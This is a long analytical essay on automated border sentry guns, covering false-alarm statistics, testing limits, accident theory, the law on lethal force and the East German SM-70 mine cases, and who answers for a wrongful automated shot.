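Some people argue for more automation because soldiers and police already shoot the wrong people. *Heart rate of fire* reports realistic simulations in which participants had to decide whether to shoot. In scenarios where nobody should have been shot, they wrongly fired in 26 of 125 runs (21%). The rate was about the same in scenarios that called for shooting, and 6% in scenarios where hostility shifted.

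*Emotional, physiological, biochemical, and behavioral responses to acute stress and uncertainty* reports an experiment in which stress and uncertainty affected military personnel differently. When targets were unclear, participants became more inclined to shoot, so they hit more enemies but also more friends. When they faced the threat of an electric shock, they responded sooner and with less confidence, but they told friend from foe just as well.

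Somebody sets the software's threshold, and fear of a shock doesn't change it. This is an advantage over a frightened soldier who has a fraction of a second to decide, but a much smaller one over an operator in a bunker, who is in less danger and can usually wait. The experiment also suggests that an unclear picture harms human judgement more than fear does, and the software has to work from the same picture. A better camera or a few more minutes would help the operator without giving the machine the decision. These experiments don't compare people with a detector on the same targets, so they cannot show which would shoot fewer people by mistake.

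### Volunteers and border operators

Most of the volunteers had no experience of the task and only seconds to look. Unlike border operators, they could not zoom in, speak to the person through a loudspeaker, send a patrol or ask a commander. These differences should help a trained operator catch more of the machine's errors than the volunteers did.

But the volunteers were also fresh, and they knew that someone was testing their judgement. The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes, and every round contained a target. An operator may sit through months of night shifts in which every alert is an animal, a branch or a fellow soldier. Hepworth and colleagues argue that findings from calm civilian settings don't always apply in war, because fear, injury and exhaustion change how people act on the same information, but they offer no experiment that measures the size of this effect.

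The cadets are a closer match to the person at the screen, but they are future officers in their late teens and early twenties, and that person may well be a junior soldier with less education and authority. Kahn and colleagues recommend repeating the test with non-commissioned officers and people later in their careers.

The percentages from these experiments therefore can't be used to estimate how often an operator at a fence would approve a wrong shot. The tendency to give way when unsure is more likely to carry over to real operators. It appeared among both students and online volunteers, and in the nine-country survey, people who had done badly in practice generally switched their answers more often. To get a figure for a real post, an army would have to slip staged intruders and recorded false alarms into ordinary shifts, with the gun locked, and count how many wrong shots its operators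 approved.

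## What false-alarm arithmetic and testing theory can show

Outsiders don't know the error rates of any sentry gun in service, but they can work out the consequences of a given rate. Suppose a sentry watches a quiet stretch of border where 200 harmless warm objects, such as deer, dogs and farm workers, move past each day, or 73,000 a year. One intruder comes each year, and the software has a 95% chance of raising an alarm for that person. These numbers are invented, but the imbalance between harmless traffic and intruders is probably realistic.

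### Why most alarms are false

If the software raises an alarm for 1% of the harmless objects, it raises 730 false alarms a year, or two a day. Over the same year it raises an average of 0.95 genuine ones. Only about 0.13% of its alarms are therefore genuine. Bayes' rule gives the general form of this calculation:

P(intruder, given an alarm) = P(alarm, given an intruder) × P(intruder) ÷ P(alarm)

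P(intruder) is the base rate, here one object in 73,001, and P(alarm) is the probability of any alarm, genuine or false. An intruder is 95 times as likely as a harmless object to set off the alarm, so an alarm multiplies the odds of an intruder by 95. But those odds start at 1 to 73,000 and rise only to about 1 to 770. With a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, the sentry would raise about 7 false alarms a year, and 11.5% of its alarms would be genuine.

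Police in South Wales had the same problem with face recognition. Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, reports that in 15 deployments at public events they caught 234 people with outstanding warrants and had 2,451 false alarms, so about 9% of the alarms were genuine. Dietterich thinks a police force could manage the false alarms by having people check every alarm. He doubts that an officer with a body camera could do this while confronting someone who may be armed.

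The share of genuine alarms also changes with the number of attackers. If 50 attackers came on a day with the usual 200 harmless objects, the sentry would raise about 47 genuine alarms and two false ones, so 96% would be genuine. An operator who had learned over quiet months to assume that alarms were caused by deer would be wrong about nearly all of them that day. Patriot crews in 2003 had the opposite problem, because they had trained for heavy missile attacks and then mostly saw friendly aircraft.

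All these calculations assume that the software wrongly raises an alarm for only 1% of farmers. A detector that only detects people would raise one for nearly every farmer. If 20 of the 200 daily objects were villagers and it detected 95% of them, it would raise about 7,600 alarms a year for harmless objects, and only one alarm in 8,000 would be for the intruder.

### What a higher threshold costs

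The sentry with the 0.01% false-alarm rate had a better detector, since it still caught 95% of intruders. An owner who only raises the threshold on the original detector gets fewer false alarms but misses more intruders. The table assumes that the scores of harmless objects and of intruders follow bell curves of the same width. Real scores may not, so the exact percentages are only illustrative.

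| False-alarm rate | False alarms a year | Chance of detecting the intruder | Share of alarms that are genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 730 | 95% | 0.13% |
| 0.1% | 73 | 81% | 1.1% |
| 0.01% | 7 | 60% | 7.6% |
| 0.001% | 0.7 | 38% | 35% |

The best threshold depends on what happens after an alarm. An operator can check two alarms a day, so a gun that waits for approval can use the threshold in the first row and miss few intruders. A gun that fires at every alarm would shoot at seven harmless objects a year even at the third row's threshold, while missing two intruders in five. An army that switches a gun from approval to automatic fire without changing the threshold would be using a setting meant for alarms that an operator checks.

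Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the outcomes are equal. This could lead an officer to favour a high threshold, since people may put a missed intruder down to bad luck but blame somebody for a wrong shot. Soldiers who rely on the gun to protect them while they sleep might prefer a lower threshold.

### How much a clean test proves

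Suppose the maker claims that the gun, in automatic mode, would fire at fewer than one harmless object in 10,000. Testers could lock the trigger, present harmless objects and count each time the gun would have fired as a failure. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After n trials without a failure, the testers can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. To support the maker's claim at that confidence level, they need about 30,000 trials without a failure. If the gun fails once, they need about 47,000 trials in total.

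Doctors know this as the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends it to surgeons, citing the statistician Hanley's 1983 paper "If nothing goes wrong is everything alright?" A surgeon who has done 30 operations without a particular complication can only rule out rates above about 10%. The rule gives an upper limit, which may be far above the true rate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that in drug safety the rule can make side effects nobody has observed look more frequent than they are. A gun that has gone through 300 trials without a failure may be excellent, but its testers can't yet show that it fails less than once in 100 trials.

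At 200 objects a day, the sentry would see 30,000 in 150 days, but a rate of one wrong shot per 10,000 objects would still mean about seven wrong shots a year at this one post. To show that the gun would fire fewer than one wrong shot a year, testers would need 219,000 trials without a wrong shot, which would take three years. Showing that it would fire fewer than one in ten years would take 30 years. Testing ten identical guns would be ten times as fast, but ten guns in service would also fire ten times as many wrong shots.

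Sixty trials without a miss are enough to show a miss rate below 5%. Testers would have to stage those intrusions, because real intruders come once a year. The volunteers would also have to behave like real intruders, who may try tricks like the Marines' cardboard box.

O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, from a statistics textbook, notes that the rule also requires independent trials and a constant probability of failure. Sightings at a border post meet neither condition. If the 30,000 sightings came from the same 100 people and animals, and the gun's mistakes depended on what each of them looked like, the testers would effectively have closer to 100 trials, and the upper limit would be about 3%.

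A gun's probability of failure changes with the weather, the season and the people using it. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* gives the example of a rifle that may rarely jam in a forest but often jam in a sandy desert, though less often if a trained marine keeps it clean. A summer without failures at the fence is therefore weak evidence of how the gun will perform in snow. The article also distinguishes unreliable weapons from ones that are reliable but used in the wrong place, such as a gun set to shoot everyone in a zone that farmers enter.

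Testers can also miss a fault because they use the machine differently from soldiers. In 1991 a Patriot battery failed to intercept an Iraqi missile that killed 28 American soldiers in their barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. According to *Machine Failing* (2024), an article on military software, a timing error made tracking less precise the longer the computer ran. Specialists had already written a fix but had not prioritized it, because they doubted that crews would run the computer that long without restarting it. A thousand one-hour tests would not reveal such a fault in a sentry gun, which an army expects to run for months.

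The rule also stops applying when the software changes, because the failure-free trials tested the old version. If the maker updated the gun every three months, the gun would encounter about 18,000 objects between updates, and the testers could never show a failure rate below about one in 6,000. They can run each new version on stored recordings, which is quick and catches many new faults. But if the developers keep adjusting the software until it passes, the recordings become training data and no longer count as an independent test.

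### One fault in every gun

A failure rate doesn't measure how much harm each failure does. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) uses the term "damage potential" for the harm a weapon could do before somebody corrects it. This depends on the weapon and its surroundings, how fast it attacks, how much ammunition it carries, how far it reaches and how long people take to intervene.

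At 600 rounds a minute, a machine gun fires 50 rounds in five seconds. An operator who has to notice a mistake, understand it and press a stop button could easily need that long. If the gun needs approval for each short burst, the operator may still approve the first mistaken burst but can refuse the second. Scharre also points out that crews of today's automatic defensive weapons are close enough to disable them by hand. A distant operator has to rely on software to stop the gun, and that software may be what has failed.

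Every gun of the same model runs the same software, so all of them may share a fault. Scharre reports that when eight F-22 fighters first flew to the Pacific, all their onboard computers shut down as they crossed the international date line. Suppose an army owns 100 sentry guns and each has a 1% chance per year of a dangerous software fault. If the faults are independent, about one gun fails each year, and the chance of ten failing in the same year is less than one in a million. If the guns share the fault, there is a 1% chance each year that all 100 fail together. The average is one failure per year in both cases, but an army would find it harder to cope with 100 failures at once.

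Scharre argues that people are safer in this respect because thousands of soldiers are extremely unlikely to all make exactly the same mistake. This is mostly right, though soldiers share training and orders, as the two Patriot crews did.

### Normal accidents and reliable organisations

Charles Perrow developed his theory of normal accidents after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. In Scharre's retelling, moisture from a leaking seal made an unrelated system shut off the cooling pumps. The emergency cooling system did not help because somebody had left a valve closed, and a repair tag hid the light that would have shown this. Then a pressure valve stuck open, and its indicator failed too. All this took 13 seconds. The operators took eight minutes to find the closed valve and more than two hours to find the open one.

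Each failure was minor by itself. Perrow argued that such combinations are unavoidable in systems that are both complex, meaning that parts affect one another in ways nobody expected, and tightly coupled, meaning that each failure leads to the next before people can step in. *Machine Failing* adds that reorganising the staff doesn't solve the problem, because tight coupling calls for central control while complexity calls for decisions by the people on the spot.

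Scharre applies this to autonomous weapons and uses the Patriot shootings as his military example. Interference, an automatic setting and a misunderstood order would each have been harmless alone, but together they killed a pilot. He concludes that failures are inevitable over a long enough period, so designers should limit the damage each one can do. Requiring human approval adds slack, as a stock exchange's circuit breaker does by halting trading when prices fall too fast.

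This only partly fits a sentry gun in automatic mode. The coupling is tight, because nothing separates the alarm from the shot, but one turret with two cameras is much simpler than a reactor. It becomes more complex when an army connects it to drones, radars and other guns. The word "inevitable" is also weaker than it seems, because anything with a constant chance of happening will happen eventually, and the theory doesn't predict whether that takes a year or a thousand. The theory is a good reason to limit the damage from a failure, but it can't replace an estimate of how often failures will occur.

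Other researchers replied by studying organisations that run dangerous technology with few accidents, such as nuclear power plants and aircraft carriers, which they called high-reliability organisations. According to Dietterich, these organisations study near misses and treat a long period without failures as a sign that they are not looking hard enough. They employ people who will interpret the same event differently, keep a small group watching the whole operation, practise improvising, and let anyone halt the work. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) explains that they address Perrow's conflict over control by letting people on the spot make the decisions, while a shared culture keeps their goals and attention to safety the same.

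The strongest evidence comes from American submarines. Scharre quotes a 2003 statement to Congress that the navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963, or one every three years. The navy then started SUBSAFE, a programme of strict checks on design, materials and construction, and lost no SUBSAFE-certified submarine in the next 40 years. At the old rate it would have lost about 13, so luck can't explain the difference. But the submarines also changed, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the programme.

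Scharre doubts that armies could hold every autonomous weapon to this standard, and the navy's record supports him. According to Dietterich, who cites a later book by Scharre, the navy introduced high-reliability practices on its Aegis cruisers after the Vincennes disaster. Such practices should get subordinates into the habit of speaking up, yet investigators of the Gettysburg shooting found that subordinates there had not done so forcefully enough. Border posts seem even less likely to meet the standard, given that South Korean commanders did not know whether their machine guns were loaded. Dietterich advises against using AI where the organisation around it can't be highly reliable, which would rule out automatic fire at many border posts.

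*Machine Failing* argues that both theories start too late, after an army has the weapon. It cites a study of military aviation accidents in which 70 to 90% of the decisions that affected safety were made at the concept stage. Hawley recalls an early Patriot control panel: "an insect could land on it even and change the settings". But the army had already paid for the panel and gave it to soldiers anyway. The article recommends letting operators try the controls early, while changes are still cheap. For a sentry gun, that would include checking whether a tired soldier can tell which mode the gun is in.

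### Fewer mistakes than a soldier

Some supporters of autonomous weapons argue that the machines only need to make fewer mistakes than soldiers. This standard is reasonable if someone measures the mistakes of both. Researchers would need to know how often soldiers and autonomous guns fire at harmless people per encounter, in the same places and with the same information. They would also need to count missed attackers, because a gun could avoid shooting harmless people by never firing at all.

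Armies record shootings much better than the thousands of occasions when a soldier saw a farmer and did not shoot, so the human error rate has no reliable denominator. Simulations are a poor substitute because their error rates depend on how difficult the designers made the scenarios.

The comparison would also need a very large number of encounters. Suppose soldiers fire at one harmless person in 10,000 and the gun at half as many. Researchers would need about 470,000 encounters each for the soldiers and the gun to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. At 200 a day for each, this would take more than six years, and the gun's software would change many times in that time. Researchers would also have to agree afterwards on who had been a lawful target. These difficulties and military secrecy probably explain why nobody seems to have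 published such a comparison for an armed sentry.

*Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* proposes comparing soldiers who use autonomous weapons with soldiers who use ordinary ones. It argues that comparing a machine with a human is the wrong test, because people set up, load and supervise the gun. Comparing the two groups of soldiers is also closer to the choice an army makes.

Multiplying the software's false-alarm rate by the operator's error rate can understate the risk of a wrong shot. If the software raises a false alarm for 1% of harmless objects and an operator wrongly approves 1% of those alarms, the result is one wrong shot in 10,000 objects, or seven a year. But this assumes that the operator is as good at rejecting hard cases as easy ones. An object that fools the software would often fool a person too, and people check less carefully when software is usually right.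 *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents* (2016), a paper from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, suggests that combining people with machines is not enough by itself to prevent unintended harm.

Soldiers can improve as well. The American research organisation CNA (2018) describes how the NATO-led force in Afghanistan changed its procedures from 2009, for example by first establishing what normal civilian activity looked like in an area. Civilian casualties fell with no apparent loss of military effectiveness. A gun that outperforms soldiers with poor procedures may therefore not outperform soldiers with good ones.

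Even if the gun clearly made fewer errors than humans, some people would still object to it. *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025) points out that many critics reject the use of autonomous weapons on principle and don't claim that humans behave well in war, so error rates don't address their objection.

### Zones, hours and holding fire

An army can reduce wrong shots without improving the detector by limiting where and when the gun may fire. Suppose it builds a fence with warning signs and lets the sentry react only inside a closed strip, which two of the 200 daily objects enter. The original detector, with its 1% false-alarm rate, would then raise about 7 false alarms a year instead of 730, and 11.5% of its alarms would be genuine. Without the fence, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.01% to achieve the same result. But the fence helps only while it keeps harmless people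 out, and a storm that knocked it down would quickly end the benefit.

A zone can also move. C-RAM, an American system that shoots down rockets and mortar rounds, automatically draws a no-fire sector around each friendly aircraft, and according to Scharre an operator still checks every target. A sentry could do the same for patrols that carry transmitters, but not for villagers, who don't carry them.

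Limiting the hours when the gun is active helps if intruders and harmless objects tend to arrive at different times. If both arrive evenly around the clock, a gun active for eight hours a day raises two-thirds fewer false alarms, but its chance of catching an intruder also falls by two-thirds, and the share of alarms that are genuine stays the same. If intruders always come at night and only ten harmless objects pass each night, a gun active only at night would raise about 36 false alarms a year. It would catch as many intruders as before until they learned its hours.

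The last choice is whether the gun fires or holds fire when nobody answers the alarm. Suppose the operator or the link is unavailable 5% of the time, at random. A gun that fires by default would shoot at about 36 harmless objects a year during these gaps and would stop one more intruder about every 21 years. Holding fire is clearly better on these numbers.

The calculation changes if the enemy cuts the link, because the outages then coincide with attacks and a far larger share of the alarms are genuine. Scharre describes a compromise in which a weapon without a link may use limited force only to defend itself. For unattended vehicles that people might tamper with, he thinks non-lethal measures would probably be most appropriate. He also doubts the military value of using fully autonomous weapons against people, since attackers on foot are slow enough for a person to approve each shot, at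 least while the link works.

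## What the law requires of an automated shot

Whether a shot is lawful depends on who the person targeted is, what they are doing and which of two bodies of law applies. International humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, governs fighting between armies or organised armed groups. International human rights law governs policing, including border policing, and still applies in war except where the law of armed conflict displaces it.

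### Fighters, civilians and suspects

The law of armed conflict lets soldiers attack enemy fighters because of their status, even while those fighters are eating or walking away. Attackers must distinguish fighters from civilians, and may attack a civilian only while that person takes a direct part in the fighting. They may not attack if they expect the harm to civilians to be excessive compared with the military advantage. They must also take precautions, including doing "everything feasible" to verify the target and calling off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. If they doubt whether somebody is a civilian, they must treat that person as one.

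Soldiers may not attack fighters who are *hors de combat* (out of the fight). These include the captured, the sick, the wounded, and those who are defenceless because of unconsciousness or shipwreck, according to *Targeting people* (Brehm, 2019), a policy note for the British campaign group Article 36. Fighters who want to surrender must make this clear, but the law prescribes no particular gesture. Fighters lose this protection if they resume fighting or try to escape. The law also forbids "denial of quarter", which means fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors.

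Police and border guards may not shoot people because of their status. The main international standard is the Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms by Law Enforcement Officials, which a United Nations congress adopted in 1990. Officers may use firearms only when less extreme means are insufficient to stop an imminent threat of death or serious injury, to prevent a particularly serious crime that gravely threatens life, or to arrest a person who presents such a danger or prevent their escape. They may shoot to kill only when this is "strictly unavoidable in order to protect life". They normally have to identify themselves, give a clear warning and allow time for a response. They must also get medical help to anyone they injure. The principles also cover soldiers who exercise police powers. They are not a treaty, but the European Court of Human Rights has drawn on them.

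Even in wartime, different shots can fall under different rules. *Defending the Boundary* (Brehm 2017), a Geneva Academy study of autonomous sentries, gives the example of a gun that guards a prisoner-of-war camp and targets anyone who tries to escape. The prisoners are enemy soldiers, but the Third Geneva Convention treats shooting at them as an extreme measure and always requires warnings first. According to an authoritative commentary on the convention, "fire may not be opened automatically" even when a prisoner crosses a marked line. The commentary dates from 1960, so this presumably refers to human guards.

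### An unarmed person in a closed zone

Suppose an unarmed person enters a fenced zone at night and does not answer a warning from a loudspeaker.

| Question | Armed conflict | Border policing |
|---|---|---|
| What could justify a shot? | The person is an enemy fighter or a civilian taking a direct part in the fighting | The person poses a grave threat to somebody's life |
| What could rule it out? | Surrender, wounds, sickness, or excessive harm to civilians nearby | Any less extreme way of dealing with the threat |
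| What does silence prove? | Little, since a civilian may also be silent | Nothing about a threat to life |
| What if the answer is unclear? | Treat the person as a civilian | Hold fire and find out more |

The European Court of Human Rights has ruled on shootings along the buffer zone that has separated the Greek and Turkish communities in Cyprus since 1974. The victims included a demonstrator who had crossed the ceasefire line to climb a flagpole and a Cypriot guard who had crossed it to greet his Turkish counterpart. Brehm concludes from these cases that authorities policing a border may not use lethal force merely because someone ignores a warning in a forbidden zone, wears an enemy uniform or appears to have a weapon. They must still judge whether force is absolutely necessary against that individual.

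A guard who meets an intruder in the dark may shoot because he fears for his own life, but an operator firing a remote gun from a bunker does not have that justification. The operator could still have to protect someone else, for example if the intruder ran towards a barracks with a bomb. Brehm leaves open the possibility of an automatic shot only against a hostage-taker who is exposed for a split second, and only if a person supervises constantly and the machine cannot hit anyone else. Replacing the machine gun with pepper spray would reduce the danger, but she argues that a person would still have to judge each use, because stopping or incapacitating someone can also violate their rights.

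In an armed conflict, whether a sentry may lawfully fire depends on who the intruder is. An enemy soldier is a lawful target even when unarmed, while a civilian does not become one by entering a closed zone. Current sentries can at best classify the intruder as a person, so the software would have to infer whether that person is a lawful target from their location and their silence when challenged. Silence is weak evidence of hostility, and a silent soldier may be too badly wounded to answer, in which case the law protects them. The software would also have to estimate whether its bullets might hit civilians further away and weigh that harm against the military advantage of stopping one person. That advantage depends on the commander's plans, which the software cannot determine from camera images.

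Someone must also decide which body of law applies, and the answer can change within minutes. A lone smuggler is a matter for the border police even if the country is at war, but a similar-looking person leading a raid may be part of an armed attack.

### Automatic-fire devices on the inner German border

East Germany used a much cruder machine to stop people crossing its border with West Germany. From late 1970 it installed about 60,000 SM-70 devices along 440 kilometres of the frontier. Brehm explains that these were mines on the border fence that sprayed fragments in one direction when somebody disturbed a tripwire. Many people wrongly imagined robotic guns because official documents called the devices automatic-fire systems.

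Stasi-Mediathek's *Information zum Diebstahl von 2 Schützenminen vom Typ SM 70* (1976), an entry in the archive of the East German secret police, notes that the SM-70 mines pointed into East German territory and that the state denied their existence. Michael Gartenschläger, a former prisoner whose freedom West Germany had bought in 1971, set out to prove they existed. In March 1976 he and his helpers set one off from a safe distance, and at first neither side realised what had happened. Two nights later he removed another and took it west. A secret police squad shot him dead about a month later when he came back for another.

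A tripwire cannot distinguish a fugitive from anything else that disturbs it, so birds, deer, wind, snow and falling branches all set the devices off. The border troops added a harmless wire for birds to perch on, but this only partly solved the problem. It is unclear how many explosions were false alarms, but animals must have greatly outnumbered fugitives along hundreds of kilometres of rural border.

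The number of people the devices killed is also uncertain. Berlin prosecutors attributed 33 of 270 border deaths to mines, including buried ones, according to figures reproduced in Klett's German teaching material *Fallanalyse Mauerbau*. After East Germany closed the border in Berlin in August 1961, its border forces killed 136 people with firearms or other violence, about four times as many as the mines did. Hertle and Sälter (2006) warn that no total is certain, because the East German authorities hid deaths whenever they could, sometimes even from the victims' families.

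The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Streletz, Kessler and Krenz v. Germany* (2001) names four men who died after setting off fragmentation mines, a type that included the SM-70. Hans-Friedrich Franck, Wolfgang Vogler, Wolfgang Bothe and Frank Mater were aged 20 to 28. Guards did not drag Vogler out of the border zone until 20 minutes after the explosion. He reached a hospital two hours later and died there.

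Three former East German leaders brought the case. Heinz Kessler had been defence minister, Fritz Streletz his deputy, and Egon Krenz the party's leader for a few weeks in 1989. German courts had convicted them of homicide after reunification, and they complained that their acts had not been crimes in East Germany at the time. The court unanimously rejected this. It held that the use of mines and automatic-fire systems, "in view of their automatic and indiscriminate effect", and the orders to "annihilate" people who violated the border had flagrantly infringed rights in East Germany's own constitution. It also held that the force used was not "absolutely necessary", since the fugitives' only aim was to leave.

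The judges had to decide whether the leaders could have known that their acts were criminal, so the ruling was not a general ban on automatic weapons. Brehm points out that the judges condemned the whole system of border control without assessing the devices in isolation. The guards' orders were about as inflexible as the tripwires, and having a person pull the trigger does little to make a shot lawful if that person's orders leave nothing to decide. East Germany stopped using the automatic devices in about 1984 but kept the orders, and in February 1989 a guard shot and killed 20-year-old Chris Gueffroy at the Berlin Wall.

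### Can a fully automatic sentry be lawful?

The law requires attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians. Many opponents of autonomous weapons argue that a machine cannot do this, so letting one fire by itself is always unlawful. ESIL's *Filling the Empty Box*, an essay on human control over weapons, lists three groups of arguments, the first being that such weapons can't comply with the law of armed conflict.

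Today's sentries cannot recognise a civilian, but using them can still be lawful. The duty to distinguish civilians from soldiers falls on the people who attack, and they can sometimes fulfil it by choosing when and where to use a weapon. For example, an artillery crew may lawfully fire a shell at a trench if it has good reason to believe that only enemy soldiers are there, even though the shell cannot recognise a civilian. Some lawyers reject a ban on autonomous weapons, including Schmitt and Thurnher in *Out of the Loop*.

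Supporters of automatic sentries therefore need a place where no civilians can be expected, and they usually choose the Korean DMZ. Velez-Green (2015), in the Lawfare essay *The South Korean Sentry*, claims that the zone is so heavily fortified that it contains no civilians. On this view, an army may reasonably presume that anyone within range of the gun is a combatant.

Taken literally, the claim about the zone is false, because the zone contains a South Korean farming village, Daeseong-dong. There may still be nobody living or working within range of a particular gun. But people also cross the zone. Brehm cites a North Korean soldier who walked across in 2015 to defect, and a South Korean civilian, wanted for assault, who crossed in 2009. Velez-Green himself says only that "most" refugees have to go around it through other countries.

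Human rights law would have protected the South Korean, so soldiers could have shot him only to protect somebody's life. The North Korean soldier is a harder case because the Korean War ended in an armistice, not a peace treaty, and it is debatable which law covers a shot there today. If it is the law of armed conflict, he was a lawful target until he clearly showed that he wanted to surrender. A defector hiding from his own side's guards may not dare to do that until he is well across. Shooting him before then might therefore be lawful, but the law would not require it, and a human operator could wait.

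The presumption that anyone who enters the zone is an enemy can also fail where crossings are rare, because its accuracy depends on what share of the entrants are enemies. If one attacker and one defector come in ten years, a gun that treats everyone as an enemy is wrong about one of the two. Like an alarm, the presumption is much more reliable during a mass assault, when most entrants are attackers, than on a quiet night.

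When an army closes an area to civilians, the law requires the closure to work. In a case Brehm discusses, a Turkish boy named Erkan Erol lost a leg when he followed his sheep into a minefield around a security post. The authorities had put up a fence and signs and warned the villagers about the mines. The European Court of Human Rights still found these measures "clearly insufficient" because the mines were on the village's grazing land. Brehm infers that a state using a weapon that anyone can set off must keep out everyone it may not lawfully kill. She concedes that the court relied on a treaty that did not exist when the boy was injured, which weakens the case as a precedent.

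The same standard would be very hard to meet at the Gaza fence. Brehm wrote in 2017 that the forbidden areas on the Gaza side were neither fenced nor clearly marked. She cited an estimate by the Israeli human rights group B'Tselem that the areas dangerous to enter made up about 35% of Gaza's arable land.

Even in a zone without civilians, the law protects people who are *hors de combat*, so the gun must not shoot a soldier again once it has wounded him so badly that he can't fight. Checking on him is feasible because the gun has a camera pointed at him. Its supporters could therefore less convincingly use the defence that an artillery crew often can't see who is wounded, which is reasonable for a barrage against a known enemy position.

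Lawyers also disagree about whether people can make these judgements in advance. Brehm writes that Schmitt and Thurnher envisage software that adjusts its limit on civilian harm and measures its own uncertainty. The legal scholars Lieblich and Benvenisti reply that nobody can determine what will be reasonable in a situation that has not yet arisen. Peter Margulies would limit the time and area in which the weapon operates alone and require frequent checks, but not approval for each shot.

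Brehm reaches a similar conclusion for combat, where she says people must control each attack, either continuously or through frequent checks. In policing, she says, a person must be actively involved in every use of force. She favours a preventive ban on autonomous weapons, but these requirements would not rule out every automatic shot. They might, for example, allow a sentry at a base under attack to fire by itself for a short time under close supervision.

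States are still negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons. In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany (2025) argues against these weapons even if they follow the rules of combat better than people do.

### Could an automatic sentry prevent a war?

Velez-Green is mainly interested in whether automatic sentries can prevent war. He argues that leaders often start wars when they expect to win, so a stronger defence makes an attack less attractive. South Korean soldiers have to cover a front of about 250 kilometres, with Seoul only 56 kilometres to the south, and they get tired and distracted. A gun that needs an operator's approval to fire would help, but several simultaneous attacks could overwhelm its operators. A gun that fires by itself under a person's supervision could respond to all of them. North Korea would then be less likely to attack because its risk of failure would be higher.

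The argument is plausible for a mass attack, but Velez-Green offers no case in which a sentry gun deterred one. It also conflicts with his claim that neither Samsung nor South Korea could admit to an automatic mode because of the bad publicity, since a deterrent works best if the enemy knows about it. A rumour of such a mode might worry North Korean planners, but probably less than an open demonstration would.

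The gun would probably add little to deterrence. Velez-Green gives its range as 800 metres, and a government planning an invasion would pay more attention to the opposing army's artillery, aircraft and allies. The gun might do more to discourage small raids, but raiders can attack it first, as Hamas did with drones at the Gaza fence.

An automatic gun could also make fighting more likely. It could return fire before an officer can assess whether the incoming shots were accidental, as those at guard post 250 may have been. It could also provoke retaliation by killing a defector or a lost soldier.

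An operator could switch off a gun that was shooting civilians, but Velez-Green admits that this might not save its first victims. He thinks that automatic sentries would "surely do more harm than good" on the border between the United States and Mexico, where most people who cross are not a military threat. He also wants defensive guns to be stationary and short-ranged, so that they cannot support an invasion.

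Deterrence does not make an individual shot lawful. East Germany's leaders also wanted to preserve their state, but the European Court of Human Rights held that this aim was subject to the need to preserve human life. The case concerned a state's own unarmed citizens, so the ruling would not protect an invading army, but its principle is relevant to a civilian defector. Much of the deterrent effect would remain if the gun normally waited for approval and officers could switch it to automatic fire during a major assault. The arguments for automatic fire are strongest then, when civilians are least likely to be approaching.

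### Who is responsible for a wrongful shot

A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, whether the fault lies with an operator, a commander or the software. It may have to pay compensation, but a person can be imprisoned only if prosecutors connect that person to the death.

The German border cases show that a person can be criminally responsible for a killing while far from the weapon. Mines caused five of the seven deaths for which Kessler was convicted, so no guard had fired at those victims. Germany's Federal Court of Justice held him and Streletz guilty of intentional homicide as "indirect principals", people who commit a crime through others. Both had sat on the National Defence Council, whose decisions were necessary for the border orders, and both knew that guards would obey those orders and that fugitives had died. Kessler was sentenced to seven and a half years, Streletz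 to five and a half, and Krenz, in a separate trial, to six and a half.

Courts could apply similar reasoning to a minister who knowingly approved a gun that shoots anyone in a zone that civilians enter. An officer who switched on its automatic mode would be even more directly involved. If the gun does what its owners intended, it is therefore not much of a defence to say that no person pulled the trigger.

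On a gun that requires approval, the operator makes the final decision and can be guilty of a crime, though a court would consider what that person could reasonably have known at the time. Judges may also disagree about how much to blame people at the bottom of the chain of command. The European Court of Human Rights upheld a former border guard's conviction on the same day it ruled against the leaders. In *Case of K.-H. W. v. Germany*, Pellonpää (2001) and a second judge dissented from the ruling on the guard, though Pellonpää had voted with the majority against the leaders.

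Responsibility is hardest to assign when nobody intended the shot. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge. An officer who used a well-tested gun in a zone he reasonably believed to be empty would probably not have committed a war crime if it killed a shepherd. Negligence could lead to a lesser charge or discipline. An engineer who concealed a known fault might also be liable, but prosecutors would need test records and software that the army and the manufacturer control. A state can still violate the right to life when nobody meant harm, as Turkey did in Erkan Erol's case.

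Brehm argues that states should have to meet a higher standard when they use weapons with such extensive surveillance, and should not be able to excuse a failure to recognise a civilian by saying that nobody was near the gun. Recordings could also help investigators. Israel's Sentry Tech reportedly recorded everything in its field of view, but according to a report Brehm cites, the army refused to say how many Palestinians the guns had killed. Press reports of one shooting in 2010 left it unclear whether the casualties were farmers or gunmen. East Germany also kept border incidents secret, and its leaders stood trial only after the state collapsed.

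## Who authorises, tests and answers for these weapons

Courts deal with a wrongful shot only after somebody has been hurt or killed, but an army has several chances to prevent one. Lawyers review a new weapon, engineers and soldiers test it, officials approve it, and commanders tell operators when they may fire. If the gun still shoots the wrong person, investigators may be able to establish why, with the help of its logs.

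### What each control can catch

States that have joined the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions must determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. The United States and Israel have not joined it, but American policy requires similar reviews. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) requires a preliminary legal review before formal development of any autonomous weapon that needs senior approval, and a full review before soldiers receive it. Lawyers could stop a gun meant to shoot anyone who enters land that villagers farm. They would probably pass one that waits for an operator's approval, because soldiers can use it lawfully. But they review the army's intended use, so they could miss what happens when a unit moves the gun to a busier fence.

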